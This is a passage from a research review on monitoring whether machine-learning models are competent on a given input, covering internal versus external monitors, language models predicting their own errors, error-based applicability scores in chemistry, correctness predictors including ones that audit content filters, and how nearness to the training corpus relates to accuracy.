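|---|---|---|---|
| Internals for both | 0.881 | 0.906 | 0.824 |
| Internals for the action only | 0.876 | 0.913 | 0.547 |
| Internals for the scene only | 0.897 | 0.771 | 0.752 |
| Outside readings for both | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.729 |

In familiar settings, outside readings worked as well as internals. In the two unfamiliar settings, removing the internals lowered the monitor's average score from 0.865 to 0.794. This is the clearest case in which internals helped, but it rests on two transfers with three training runs each. In addition, a monitor with internals for only one of the two did worse on average in the unfamiliar settings than a monitor with none.

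The gain also depended on how the monitor used the internals. SAFE, an existing monitor that learns directly from a model's activations, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 in familiar settings, but this fell to 0.50 when Yang and colleagues moved it to the new model. Two networks can arrange the same information differently in their activations, so a rule learned from one may not work on the other. A more general signal, such as a drop in the variety of actions, can apply to both. Even the fully external version of Tri-Info scored 0.859 on the new model, far higher than SAFE did with internals.

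### Whether language models predict their own errors best

A language model might have information about its own correctness that no outsider has, much as people can sense whether they know a name before they recall it. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models* by training language models to predict whether an answer is right. A model with such private information should predict its own errors better than another model can.

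Their main test used two large models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They recorded which questions each model got right and trained a copy of each to predict both records. One version of the predictor received only the question, and the other also received the answer. The figures are AUROCs.

| Predictor | Model being judged | Question only | Question and answer |
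|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

When the predictors saw the answers, Qwen was much better than Llama at judging whether Llama's answers were correct. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it got 83.5% of the questions right and Llama got 78.3%. A predictor that knows the right answer can check whether the other model gave it. When the predictors saw only the questions, they had no answers to check, and the two were about equally good at predicting Llama's errors.

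Xiao and colleagues emphasise accuracy, which makes the question-only result look more conclusive than it is. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But always predicting that Llama was right would score about 78%, so neither figure shows much skill. AUROC is more informative. To separate self-knowledge from general skill, we can compare the average AUROC when the two models judge themselves with the average when they judge each other. With the question only, these averages are 0.755 and 0.743, an advantage of 0.012 for self-judgement. Two pairs of smaller models give advantages of 0.009 and 0.005. The study reports no margins of error, so even these small advantages may be due to chance.

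When the answer is included, the other model does better on average, by 0.830 to 0.813 for the large pair and by 0.797 to 0.783 for a pair of smaller ones. This is probably because a model that has learned something false will tend both to give the wrong answer and to rate it as correct, while another model may not have learned the same error. Xiao and colleagues also compared five models that had not been trained for the task and again found no consistent advantage for self-judgement.

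A predictor that is separate from the models it judges can serve many of them. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, on the combined records of eight models. Its accuracy averaged 82.9%, compared with 80.7% for eight separate predictors trained on one model each. It also worked on Phi-3-mini, which was not among the models it was trained on, with an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on that model. On Llama3-70B's answers, its AUROC was 0.849, compared with only 0.584 for Llama's stated probability of being right.

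Giving this predictor the letter of the chosen answer along with the question raised its accuracy by 7 percentage points, and adding the full written response raised it further. Wording such as "I believe the answer is" can hint at how reliable a response is. After training on MMLU, the predictor ranked answers to trivia questions as well as one trained on trivia, but its probabilities were off by about 10 percentage points on average, and it needed some trivia results to correct them.

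### Errors that only one model makes

Language models tend to fail on the same questions, so an outsider can often predict a model's errors just by recognising hard questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that this could hide a model's private knowledge of whether it is right. If two models are both right or both wrong on 80% of questions, information about one model's success is also information about the other's.

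The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. Each probe used one model's activations from after it had processed the question and before it had answered. The self-probe used the target model's own activations, and an outside probe used those of another model, or of a network that only produces representations of texts. The researchers tested three target models with 7 to 9 billion weights on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems.

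On the full test sets, the results matched those of Xiao and colleagues. Outside probes did as well as self-probes for all three models in mathematics and for two of the three on factual questions. Where a self-probe had an advantage, its model's activations were also unusually good at predicting the other models' errors, which suggests that the advantage came from a better representation of the questions rather than from self-knowledge.

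Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one of the two models got right and the other got wrong. Self-probes beat outside probes in all nine combinations of target model and factual data set, by about 5%, but still had no advantage in mathematics. On factual questions, the advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew towards the later ones. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the activations reflect whether the model has retrieved a particular fact from memory, which differs between models, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem is more visible from outside.

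Testing only on questions where the models differ puts outside probes at a disadvantage. Suppose an outside probe could predict perfectly whether its own model will be right. With 80% agreement between the models, it would be right about the target on 80% of all questions, but wrong on every question where they differ. Part of the measured advantage may therefore come from the selection misleading the outside probe, rather than from anything extra in the target's activations. The result is still evidence that activations contain model-specific information, because a clue must be specific to one model to mislead in this way. In mathematics, the models agreed on about 75% of problems and the same handicap applied, yet no gap appeared.

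All the probes also did much worse on these questions than on the full sets. The questions on which models differ are often ones each model is unsure about, and it is harder to predict whether a model will answer those correctly, whether from inside or outside the model.

### Predicting success during the reasoning

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, looked for signs of success in a model that had started to reason but had not yet stated an answer. The model, Ouro-RLTT, is "looped", meaning it runs the same 48 layers four times for every token (a word or part of a word), which produces several sets of activations to read. The model had to decide whether a statement followed from a few facts and rules.

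An earlier version of the test used everything before the line with the final answer. Kirin then found that 56% of the responses in one set had already stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been evaluating a stated answer rather than predicting success. The new test used only the first 48 tokens, and only when they contained no answer. A probe on the activations predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model assigned to its own words.

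The word probabilities were a weak comparison, which may exaggerate the apparently large advantage of internals. On 1,164 further questions, Kirin combined these probabilities with simple facts about each question and got predictions about as good as the probe's. Adding the activations raised the AUROC by about 0.05, but this estimate was too uncertain to tell whether the gain was real.

To remove the effect of difficulty, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe rated the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, but the result is still clearly above 50%. So the activations reflect how a particular attempt is going, which a monitor that sees only the question could not detect. The same comparison was inconclusive on grade-school mathematics and on a related version of the model.

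The written reasoning contained much of the same information. A language model trained to read the same 48 tokens predicted success about as well as the probe, both across questions and between answers to the same question. Kirin also found that the early signal added nothing measurable once a monitor could check how far several finished attempts at a question agreed.

### Where the results agree and where they conflict

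On familiar inputs, the model's internals added little to a monitor that already had good outside evidence. This was true for the driving models, the robots and most of the language model tests. The outside monitors that did well had all learned from labelled answers or a record of failures. Novelty scores, which use neither, did poorly whether researchers computed them from the input or from the model's activations. The data a monitor learns from therefore seems to matter more than its access to the model's internals.

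The driving tests used only familiar data, so they can't show whether internals would have helped on new roads or with a new model. Their results therefore don't necessarily contradict those from robots in unfamiliar settings. SAFE's collapse shows that using internals can also make a monitor more fragile, since it may learn details specific to one network. A buyer who can't see inside a closed model may be better off with a good external monitor than with an internal one that stops working at the next update.

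Xiao and colleagues and Ashuach and colleagues disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found little or no self-advantage when they tested on all questions. Ashuach and colleagues found an advantage on the fifth of factual questions where two models differ. Someone who wants to know which of a single model's answers to trust would gain almost nothing from it. It could matter more to someone deciding which of two models to believe, because a measure of how hard a question is for both models doesn't help with that choice.

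The probes in that study read only the question, though, and an external monitor can usually also read the answer. In the comparison between Qwen and Llama, seeing the answer raised the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.12. None of these studies gave an external monitor both the answer and the language model's activations, then tested it on factual questions where models differ. That experiment would show whether the private information is still useful once the answer is known.

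## Monitors that learn from a model's past errors

A monitor with a record of the model's right and wrong answers can estimate how well the model did on inputs similar to a new one. That is much closer to the definition of competence than the new input's distance from the training data, which a monitor can estimate from the training data alone. For example, if the training set is full of ordinary esters, a distance monitor would rate the unusually toxic esters in the OECD guidance as close to the training data. But if the model was badly wrong on six of the last eight toxic esters, a monitor with those results can reject the ninth.

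The record of a model's errors has to come from inputs outside its training set, because a model can fit its training labels closely and still fail on new inputs. Developers often use cross-validation, which predicts each training example's label with a model trained without that example. Someone monitoring a closed model can instead run it on their own labelled examples.

### Errors on the nearest molecules

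Clark (2009), in *DPRESS*, combined distance and past errors in one formula for the uncertainty of a prediction:

s = s\* + γ\*·d/d₀

Here s\* is the size of the model's error on the nearest training molecule, d is the distance to that molecule, and d₀ is the overall spread of the training data. γ\* sets how fast the uncertainty grows with distance from that neighbour. To calculate the γ values, Clark predicts each training molecule with a model built from the others, squares the error, and divides it among those others, giving larger shares to the nearer ones. A molecule with badly predicted neighbours therefore gets a large γ.

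The formula has the same form as the earlier ceiling on the error, but DPRESS has a separate slope for each training molecule. An activity cliff therefore mainly affects the estimates near it, and the formula estimates a typical error instead of the largest possible one.

Clark tested the method on 304 molecules that block COX-2, an enzyme targeted by anti-inflammatory drugs. Models trained on 75 of them predicted the other 229. In Clark's plots, the regions with high estimated uncertainty broadly matched those with large errors. The largest errors were not concentrated among isolated molecules or at the edges of the data, where leverage would lead one to expect them. Distance still mattered, because far too many errors exceeded the estimates when γ was set to zero.

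The quality of the record of past errors also mattered. Five of the training sets were chosen to be diverse, but the sixth was drawn at random, so it contained many similar molecules. In cross-validation on the sixth set, one kind of model had a typical error of 0.49 log units, compared with 0.74 on new molecules. Errors also exceeded the DPRESS estimates more often than they should have. Similar molecules in a training set make the recorded errors too low, just as they inflate test scores.

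Toplak, Močnik and colleagues (2014), in *Assessment of Machine Learning Reliability Methods for Quantifying the Applicability Domain*, compared ten reliability scores on 20 data sets, with three modelling methods and three sets of descriptors. One score, the local cross-validation error, averages the errors on a molecule's nearest neighbours:

LCV = Σ dᵢ·|yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / Σ dᵢ

where dᵢ is the distance to neighbour i, yᵢ is its measured value, and ŷᵢ is the prediction for it from a model trained without it. The table applies the error-based scores to two invented molecules with three neighbours each. For DPRESS, it assumes that d₀ is 1, that s\* is 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B, and that γ\* is 1 for A and 0.5 for B.

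| | Molecule A | Molecule B |
|---|---|---|
| Distances to the neighbours | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 |
| Errors on the neighbours when left out | 0.9, 1.2, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 |
| Average distance | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Local cross-validation error | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| DPRESS | 0.4 | 0.3 |

By distance, A is the safer prediction. By either error-based score, B is. (The published LCV formula gives farther neighbours more weight, which seems the wrong way round. Weighting by 1/dᵢ instead gives 0.93 and 0.19, so here it makes little difference.)

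The two distance scores ranked last in most of the experiments. The local cross-validation error was the best score for support vector machines and one of the better ones for random forests. The highest correlations between a score and the error were only about 0.5, so the best scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in errors. Both distance scores were versions of Mahalanobis distance, which also did poorly in the weather study, so the comparison doesn't show that scores based on past errors are better than every kind of distance score. As in Klingspohn and colleagues' tests, random splits also left few novel molecules for a distance score to detect.

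For partial least squares, a linear method, the best score was the average measured value of the neighbours minus the model's prediction. The comparison was uneven, because Toplak and colleagues tested this score against the signed error and most of the others against the size of the error. If the score predicts the direction of the error, a developer can improve the model by adding the score to its prediction. A linear model misses curves in the data that a local average can follow, so this score may have worked mainly by detecting a fault that the developer could have fixed.

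Toplak and colleagues also set a cutoff using the same shuffling as Schultz and colleagues. They shuffled the training labels 100 times and recorded the reliability scores that resulted when there was nothing to learn. The monitor accepts a molecule only if its real score is better than about 95% of those scores. With random forests and a score based on disagreement between retrained models, the monitor accepted between 3% and 47% of the molecules in each of ten small data sets. The average error among accepted molecules was lower in eight of the ten. The reduction was sometimes large, as in one set where the error fell from 0.68 to 0.45 log units with 20% of molecules accepted, but 3% of the smallest sets is only three or four molecules.

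### Correctness predictors that see only the input

Instead of averaging over neighbours, a developer can use the record of errors to train a correctness predictor, a separate model that learns which inputs the first model tends to get wrong. *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) describes an early example called ALERT. It was applied to several image-processing programs, including one that labels every pixel of an image as road, sky, grass and so on, and another that works out how the camera was turned. ALERT learns from general features of each image, such as colour and texture, and from the program's measured accuracy on that image. It then predicts the program's accuracy on a new image without running the program.

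The monitor is meant to catch what Zhang and colleagues call "familiar but difficult instances", rather than inputs from a new source. When tested on a robot's camera, it flagged images with strong shadows or bad exposure. When the task was estimating a camera's direction, it flagged photos of rooms that didn't clearly show the main lines of the walls and ceiling.

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why information that predicts a vision program's errors can't always be used to prevent them. Some vision programs don't learn from data, so there is no training to improve. And when an image has thousands of pixels to label, knowing that the labelling is bad isn't enough to find the right one.

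The objection is stronger for yes-or-no tasks. If a monitor finds a group of inputs on which the model is wrong 70% of the time, a developer can reverse those answers and cut the error rate to 30%. A well-trained model should therefore not be wrong more than half the time on any recognisable group. The monitor can still find groups on which the model is close to guessing. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a program that decides whether an object is red. If the object appears in a black-and-white photograph, a monitor can detect that the answer is unreliable, but not what the answer should be.

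Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, proposed that every AI system in use should come with its own correctness predictor, which they call an assessor. Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022), in *Reject Before You Run*, built one for language models that tidy up data, for example by rewriting dates in a standard format. The assessor was a random forest. Its inputs were simple facts about the prompt, such as whether a piece of text contains a dot or starts with a digit, as well as which language model would answer and how many worked examples the prompt contained.

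Across four sizes of GPT-3, this assessor predicted success with an AUROC of 0.916, while the probability that GPT-3 gave its own answer scored 0.929. The assessor takes far less compute to run, and a user can skip the language model when failure is likely. But the test prompts came from the same tasks as the training prompts. The number of worked examples also strongly predicts success, since the largest GPT-3 was right 56% of the time with one example and almost 90% with ten. Some of the AUROC may therefore come from counting examples rather than recognising hard inputs.

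### Rating what a question demands

Whether a question contains a dot is a poor predictor of its difficulty outside such tasks. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) looked for a description that would apply to any question. They wrote 18 scales, each rating one kind of demand from 0 to "5 or more", such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, or working out what another person believes. A 19th number measures how hard it is to guess the answer. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales.

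A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right. If a model's ability in logical reasoning is 2 and a question demands 4, the model will probably fail, even if that kind of question is common. One of the 18 scales measures how unusual the question is, and the monitor learns from the model's past errors how much weight to give that scale.

For each of 15 language models, the researchers trained a random forest on these ratings and that model's record of right and wrong answers. They compared it with two other input-only predictors: a small LLaMA language model trained to predict success from the question, and a random forest that used the average of the question's word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words). The table gives AUROCs averaged over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

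| Description of the question | Familiar data | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of its demands | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Its full text, read by LLaMA | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Average of its word vectors | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On the kind of data the predictors had learned from, the ratings did no better than LLaMA, but they did better on new tasks and benchmarks. Word vectors mostly reflect a question's topic, and questions on the same topic may be hard in one benchmark and easy in another.

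For the largest LLaMA model tested, the word-vector predictor had an AUROC of 0.389 on new benchmarks, well below guessing. This may be partly an effect of the test. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right on one benchmark and 50 of 100 on another. A predictor that learns only the average success rate would predict 50% for the first benchmark after training on the second, and 90% for the second after training on the first. Its AUROC over all 200 questions pooled together would be 0.26, although it has no information about individual questions. A pooled AUROC can also be too high, because a predictor can raise it just by telling an easy benchmark from a hard one.

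### Checking a content filter

Companies that offer AI services often use a content filter to block harmful requests and attempts to manipulate the model. Privacy rules may forbid staff to read what users write, so nobody can check the filter's decisions on real traffic. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) trains correctness predictors for this situation. A predictor receives a text and the filter's yes-or-no decision, but has no access to the filter's internals. It learns only from public data sets with known answers.

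The filters in the test were three models with public weights, standing in for closed ones. The researchers used 13 data sets and held out each in turn, so that the predictor always faced a new source. They tried three families of predictor:

- GPT-5.4, given instructions and ten examples of the filter's past decisions marked right or wrong
- a small neural network that receives the text as a list of 3,072 numbers
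- smaller language models trained specifically for the task, the best of which was Phi-4

The table shows how often each predictor was right about whether the filter had decided correctly, averaged over the 13 held-out data sets. The figure for always trusting the filter is the filter's own accuracy. The GPT-5.4 figures are for the best of three ways of choosing the instructions and examples.

| Filter | Always trust the filter | GPT-5.4 | Small network | Phi-4 |
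|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 58% | 84% | 73% | 73% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 69% | 83% | 70% | 76% |

The results vary widely between data sets. On seven of the 13, the version of GPT-5.4 that gained an average of 11 percentage points on Qwen3Guard did no better than always trusting the filter.

Because the filter's decision is either yes or no, knowing whether it is right also reveals the correct decision. Reversing the decisions that GPT-5.4 marked as wrong would make Granite Guardian right 84% of the time. So GPT-5.4 may simply be better than the filter at recognising attacks. Faulkner and colleagues don't report how well GPT-5.4 does without the examples of past decisions, so the study can't show how much those examples helped. A company might still prefer to run the cheaper filter on everything and send only doubtful cases to the stronger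 model.

Phi-4 and the small network also gave probabilities, so their predictions can be ranked. Phi-4's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.78, depending on the filter, and the small network's was between 0.69 and 0.71. These figures are averaged over AUROCs computed separately for each data set, so a predictor can't raise them by telling easy data sets from hard ones. But it can still raise them by using only the filter's decision. Some of the data sets, such as AdvBench, contain only harmful requests, so every "harmless" decision on them is wrong and every "harmful" one is right. A predictor that rates every "harmless" decision as more likely to be wrong than any "harmful" one would have a perfect AUROC there, whatever the text. The filters missed about half of all attacks and raised few false alarms, so a predictor could easily learn this rule.

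In the strictest setting, not even a program is allowed to see the text. Faulkner and colleagues therefore reduced each of the 3,072 numbers to a one or a zero and flipped some at random. With this description, the small network's AUROC fell to between 0.57 and 0.66. For two of the three filters, the network could accept less than 2% of decisions while keeping the error rate among those it accepted to 10%.

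### The monitor's own limits

All these monitors are learned models, so they have limits of competence too. A correctness predictor is trained on a record of errors and may be unreliable on inputs unlike those in the record. If both the model and the monitor are unreliable on a new kind of input, the user can't count on the monitor to catch the model's errors. A second monitor that checked the first would have the same limitation.

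Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of familiar inputs and 40% of new ones. An error predictor that gets no useful signal from the new inputs may assign them all the average error rate in its record, 10%, and accept them. A simple distance monitor would reject them. DPRESS is partly protected against this because its error estimate grows with distance even when the nearest neighbour's error is small.

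Tests on new data confirm that correctness predictors have such limits. In the study of demands, every predictor did worse on new benchmarks. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for pairs of a language model and an assessor, also reports lower scores on unfamiliar data. The best pairs on unfamiliar data were not the best on familiar data, so a developer who chooses a monitor by its scores on familiar data may choose the wrong one. The size of the drop depended heavily on how the input was described. Predictors that used ratings of demands kept about three-quarters of their advantage over guessing, which fell from 0.339 to 0.247 above the chance score of 0.5, while those that used word vectors lost all of theirs.

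The predicted probabilities worsened more than the rankings. For the predictor that used ratings, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates grew from 1 percentage point on familiar data to 4 on new benchmarks, and for LLaMA from 4 to 12. Every predictor of filter errors that gave probabilities was off by more than 20 points on average. A monitor may therefore still rank riskier answers first even when its estimates of the risk are no longer usable.

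These tests don't show whether the monitor and the model fail on the same inputs. The researchers held out data from the monitor but left the language models and filters unchanged, and these may have seen similar data in training. The results therefore show that a monitor can lose accuracy on inputs that may be familiar to the model. A full test of the objection would need inputs that are new to both.

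A developer can extend a monitor's competence without changing the model by labelling more of the model's answers. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues expect that a record covering more combinations of demands would make the monitor as accurate on new tasks as on familiar ones, but they have not shown this. A developer can also measure how far a new input is from the record of errors and reject inputs that are too far from it. This check works for a closed model whose training data are secret, because whoever built the monitor has the record. It would show whether the monitor has evidence about similar inputs, but not whether the model's answer is right.

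Accurate models are harder to monitor in this way because they make few errors for a monitor to learn from. OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 language models, got about 2,500 of the 16,108 questions wrong. A model with a 1% error rate would get only about 160 wrong. The AUROC for o1 fell by 0.14 from familiar data to new benchmarks, compared with 0.06 for the less accurate GPT-4o. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute part of the drop to a lack of very hard questions.

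The record also goes out of date when a developer replaces the model. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) aims to reduce the testing needed for a new record by predicting a new model's success from its results on a few test questions. The predictor that Xiao and colleagues trained on eight models' records worked on a ninth without any new labels, but all nine models answered the same kind of exam questions.

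## Language models and nearness to the training corpus

A chemist can compare a new molecule with each of the 644 compounds in a training set, but a language model's training text, or corpus, is far larger. OLMo-2, a family of models whose developers published the corpus, learned from about four trillion tokens. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a searchable index of that text takes up 28 terabytes. Most users can't search a model's corpus at all, because full access to a new model's training data is increasingly rare (Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues, 2024, *LMD3*).

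Developers also train a model further after this first stage, called pretraining. For example, T5 v1.1 XL and Flan-T5 XL were both pretrained on the corpus C4, but Flan-T5 XL was then trained on more than 1,800 tasks. A question's distance from C4 is the same for both models, so it can't reflect what the extra training changed.

It is also unclear which kind of nearness to measure. A question can resemble the corpus in its topic, its wording, the facts it requires or the reasoning it requires. "Which country is larger, France or Brazil?" is close in topic, wording and facts, since the wording is plain and any large corpus includes both areas many times. But the model also has to compare the two areas, and it can be trained on both figures without learning to compare them.

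### Familiar text and hard tasks

Many researchers have assumed that a language model does better on tasks whose text resembles its corpus. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, tested this with three kinds of measure:

- Word similarity compares how often words and short sequences of words occur in the task and in the corpus.
- Embedding similarity uses a separate network to turn each text into a list of numbers, then compares a test example with every document in the corpus.
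- Perplexity measures how badly a trained model predicts a text. Low perplexity suggests that the text is familiar.

The first experiment used one task in several languages. Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on a mostly English corpus called the Pile, had to tell whether a post came from a forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science. It did best in English, the language whose word frequencies were closest to the Pile's. When the researchers translated a growing share of each post into another language, accuracy tended to fall smoothly.

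The pattern disappeared across different tasks. On the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of tests, no measure of similarity correlated significantly with Pythia's scores. The two strongest correlations were in the unexpected direction, with higher scores on the less similar tasks. However, the test was not very sensitive. The published p-values imply only about 16 tasks, and after correcting for 30 comparisons, a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.7 to be significant. One correlation for Flan-T5, based on pairs of neighbouring words, reached 0.67 in the expected direction.

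A second test is closer to a monitor's job of judging single questions. Within each task, the examples that Pythia got right were not significantly closer to any document in the Pile than the ones it got wrong. Yauney and colleagues acknowledge that all these tasks may be so close to the corpus that the remaining differences don't matter. Zhu and Liu had the same problem of a narrow range with PFAS. The three kinds of measure also ranked different tasks as closest.

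In their simplest example, they took forum posts like the ones in the first task and asked whether the author had posted before or after noon. The text was about as similar to the Pile as before, but accuracy dropped to chance.

### The density of related text

Kirchenbauer and colleagues got a more positive result. They measured how densely training text surrounds a question, with the same kind of estimate that Schultz and colleagues used for materials. In their first experiment, they chose 1,000 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions and added paraphrases or exact copies of them to the data used to fine-tune Llama 2 7B. The model's accuracy on those questions rose with the number of copies. The density score reliably predicted the gain, although it used neither the correct answers nor the model's outputs.

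The next experiment used the natural variation in the Pile, which was split into about 3.5 billion passages of about 50 words each. For passages from the Pile, Pythia's perplexity fell clearly as the density of the 1,000 nearest passages rose. For MMLU questions, density did not predict the perplexity of the question, and the perplexity of the correct answer fell only slightly as density rose. When density was measured from a random sample of passages instead, perplexity on the Pile passages rose weakly with density. A full density estimate combines the nearest passages with the random sample, but gives the nearest passages a weight of only 1,000 in 3.5 billion, so the random sample dominates the result. For text, it therefore seems better to measure only the nearest neighbours.

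Only one of the two studies controlled for difficulty. Kirchenbauer and colleagues chose the planted questions at random, so these were on average as hard as the others, and only the density changed. BIG-bench Lite's tasks differ in difficulty as well as similarity, and differences in difficulty can easily hide a modest effect of similarity. When Yauney and colleagues held the task fixed and changed only the language, they too found that similarity mattered.

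They also measured success differently. The pretraining results in *LMD3* concern perplexity, which can improve without changing any answer. If a model raises the right option's probability from 20% to 30% while giving a wrong option 40%, its perplexity on the right option falls but it still answers wrongly. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that their shorter passages may also have helped, but they didn't test this.

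Later work has varied the corpus instead of the questions. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models from scratch on different corpora with the same recipe, then compared their scores on the same benchmarks. Their measure is

UCE = −Σ Q(w) · log₂ P(w)

where Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w, and P(w) is the share in the corpus. If one corpus contains every word of the benchmark twice as often as another does, its score is one bit lower. On all eight benchmarks they plotted for their largest model, the order of three corpora by this measure matched the order by accuracy. They also filtered one corpus to bring its words closer to those of seven target tasks. Average accuracy on those tasks rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit, while accuracy on four other tasks showed no trend. *Language Models Improve When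 Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) also selects training documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, and its title states the result.

This is good evidence that the choice of corpus affects what a model can do, which is useful to someone assembling training data. A monitor, however, deals with a fixed model and corpus and with questions that vary in difficulty. Yauney and colleagues found no relationship between nearness to the corpus and performance in that situation.

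### How often names occur together

The link is clearer for narrow facts, such as who directed a film. Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models answer fewer questions correctly when the people, places and things involved are rare in the training corpus. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) describes that relationship as causal.

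Counting such mentions is harder than searching for a name, because "Buffalo" can mean a city or its football team, and a passage may call the team "the Bills" or just "they". So in *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) marked which of more than seven million people, places and other entities each passage of English Wikipedia mentions, directly or indirectly. They then trained 12 small models on that text and tested them on PopQA, a set of questions that each link a subject to an answer.

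The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than counts of either one alone or how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. The models correctly answered up to 66% of the questions whose subject and answer often occur together, but only 7.4% of the whole set, which is mostly about rare facts. Larger models did better on facts found in at least 100 passages but improved little on rarer ones, though the largest had only a billion parameters.

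A monitor can't use this count directly, because computing it requires knowing the correct answer. It can instead measure how common the question's words and names are, or how often they occur together with the model's answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested word counts on models trained on RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. For questions the models had to answer from memory, the frequency of the question's wording in the corpus predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.6. The probability the model assigned to its own answer was a better predictor on every data set. Exact wording is a poor guide partly because even ordinary questions often contain new wording. In one set, 21% of the four-token sequences and 44% of the five-token sequences appeared nowhere in the corpus.

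Adding the counts to the model's probability helped a little. On one set of trivia questions, a small decision tree improved from 77.3% to 78.1%. On a harder set, it improved from 59% to 73%, but a cutoff on the probability alone reached 64%, and results varied widely between runs. Some of the gain came from catching outputs in which the model printed "Q:" instead of an answer.

### A monitor that counts, step by step

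QuCo-RAG, the system that Min and colleagues built, uses both of the substitutes just described, and it counts names instead of all words. It decides when a language model should look something up, and it never reads the model's probabilities or activations. It works as follows:

1. A small program picks out the names in the question.
2. The system counts how often each name occurs in OLMo-2's four-trillion-token corpus and averages the counts. If the average is below 1,000, it searches Wikipedia and gives the model three passages before the model starts to answer.
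3. The model writes a sentence. Another small language model turns any factual claim in it into a first name, a relation and a second name, such as "Kumbasaram, released in, 2017".
4. The system counts the stretches of 1,000 tokens in the corpus that contain both names. If a claim's count is zero, it searches for the first name and the relation, and the model rewrites the sentence.

The check in step 2 is input-only, while the one in step 4 also uses the model's answer.

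One test question asks for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The film's name was rare in the corpus, so the system ran a search, and the model correctly named Xawery Żuławski as the director. It then gave his mother's name as Anna Żuławski. Those two names never occur together in the corpus, so the system searched again, and the model found the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

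The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on 2WikiMultihopQA, where each question requires several facts. "Best alternative" is the highest score among the other look-up methods tested on that model, several of which use the model's probabilities or internals. For the last four models, whose corpora are not public, the system still counted names in OLMo-2's corpus.

| Model | No look-ups | Best alternative | QuCo-RAG |
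|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.1 | 25.3 | 32.7 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 33.3 | 37.4 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.5 | 33.5 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26.4 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.7 | 60.0 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5-chat | 50.1 | 51.0 | 59.7 |

These scores measure the whole system, including how well it words its searches, so they can't show how good the monitor is by itself. A comparison on OLMo-2-7B isolates the monitor better. Looking up every question once gave 23.7% correct answers. Looking up only the questions with rare names, using the same search, gave 27.6% with fewer look-ups. So the count helps identify which questions are worth looking up.

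It is much less useful for predicting errors. Min and colleagues report how often OLMo-2-7B answered correctly without look-ups at different name frequencies. The figures below combine their frequency groups.

| Average count of the question's names | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 416 | 12.5% |
| 51 to 1,000 | 335 | 25% |
| More than 1,000 | 249 | 25% |

Accuracy doubles once the names are no longer very rare, then stops rising. The cutoff of 1,000 flags three-quarters of the questions. The error rate is 75% among the unflagged questions, compared with 80% among all questions. The AUROC calculated from the eight groups in the original is about 0.60, close to what Zhang and colleagues found for the wording of questions.

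The check on the answer contributed more to the system than the check on the question. Removing it lowered the score on OLMo-2-7B from 32.7% to 27.6%, while removing the check on the question lowered it to 30.2%. Min and colleagues attribute the method's success on models with unknown corpora to the large overlap between collections of web text. Another likely reason is that the check on the answer uses the corpus more as a very large reference work than as a record of one model's training. If two names never occur together in four trillion tokens, that is evidence against a claim linking them, whatever the model was trained on.

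### The distance of the question and of the answer

A question and its answer can be at very different distances from the training corpus. When a model was asked for the name of a director's mother, the question was ordinary, but the name the model invented was far from the corpus, so only the answer's distance revealed the error.

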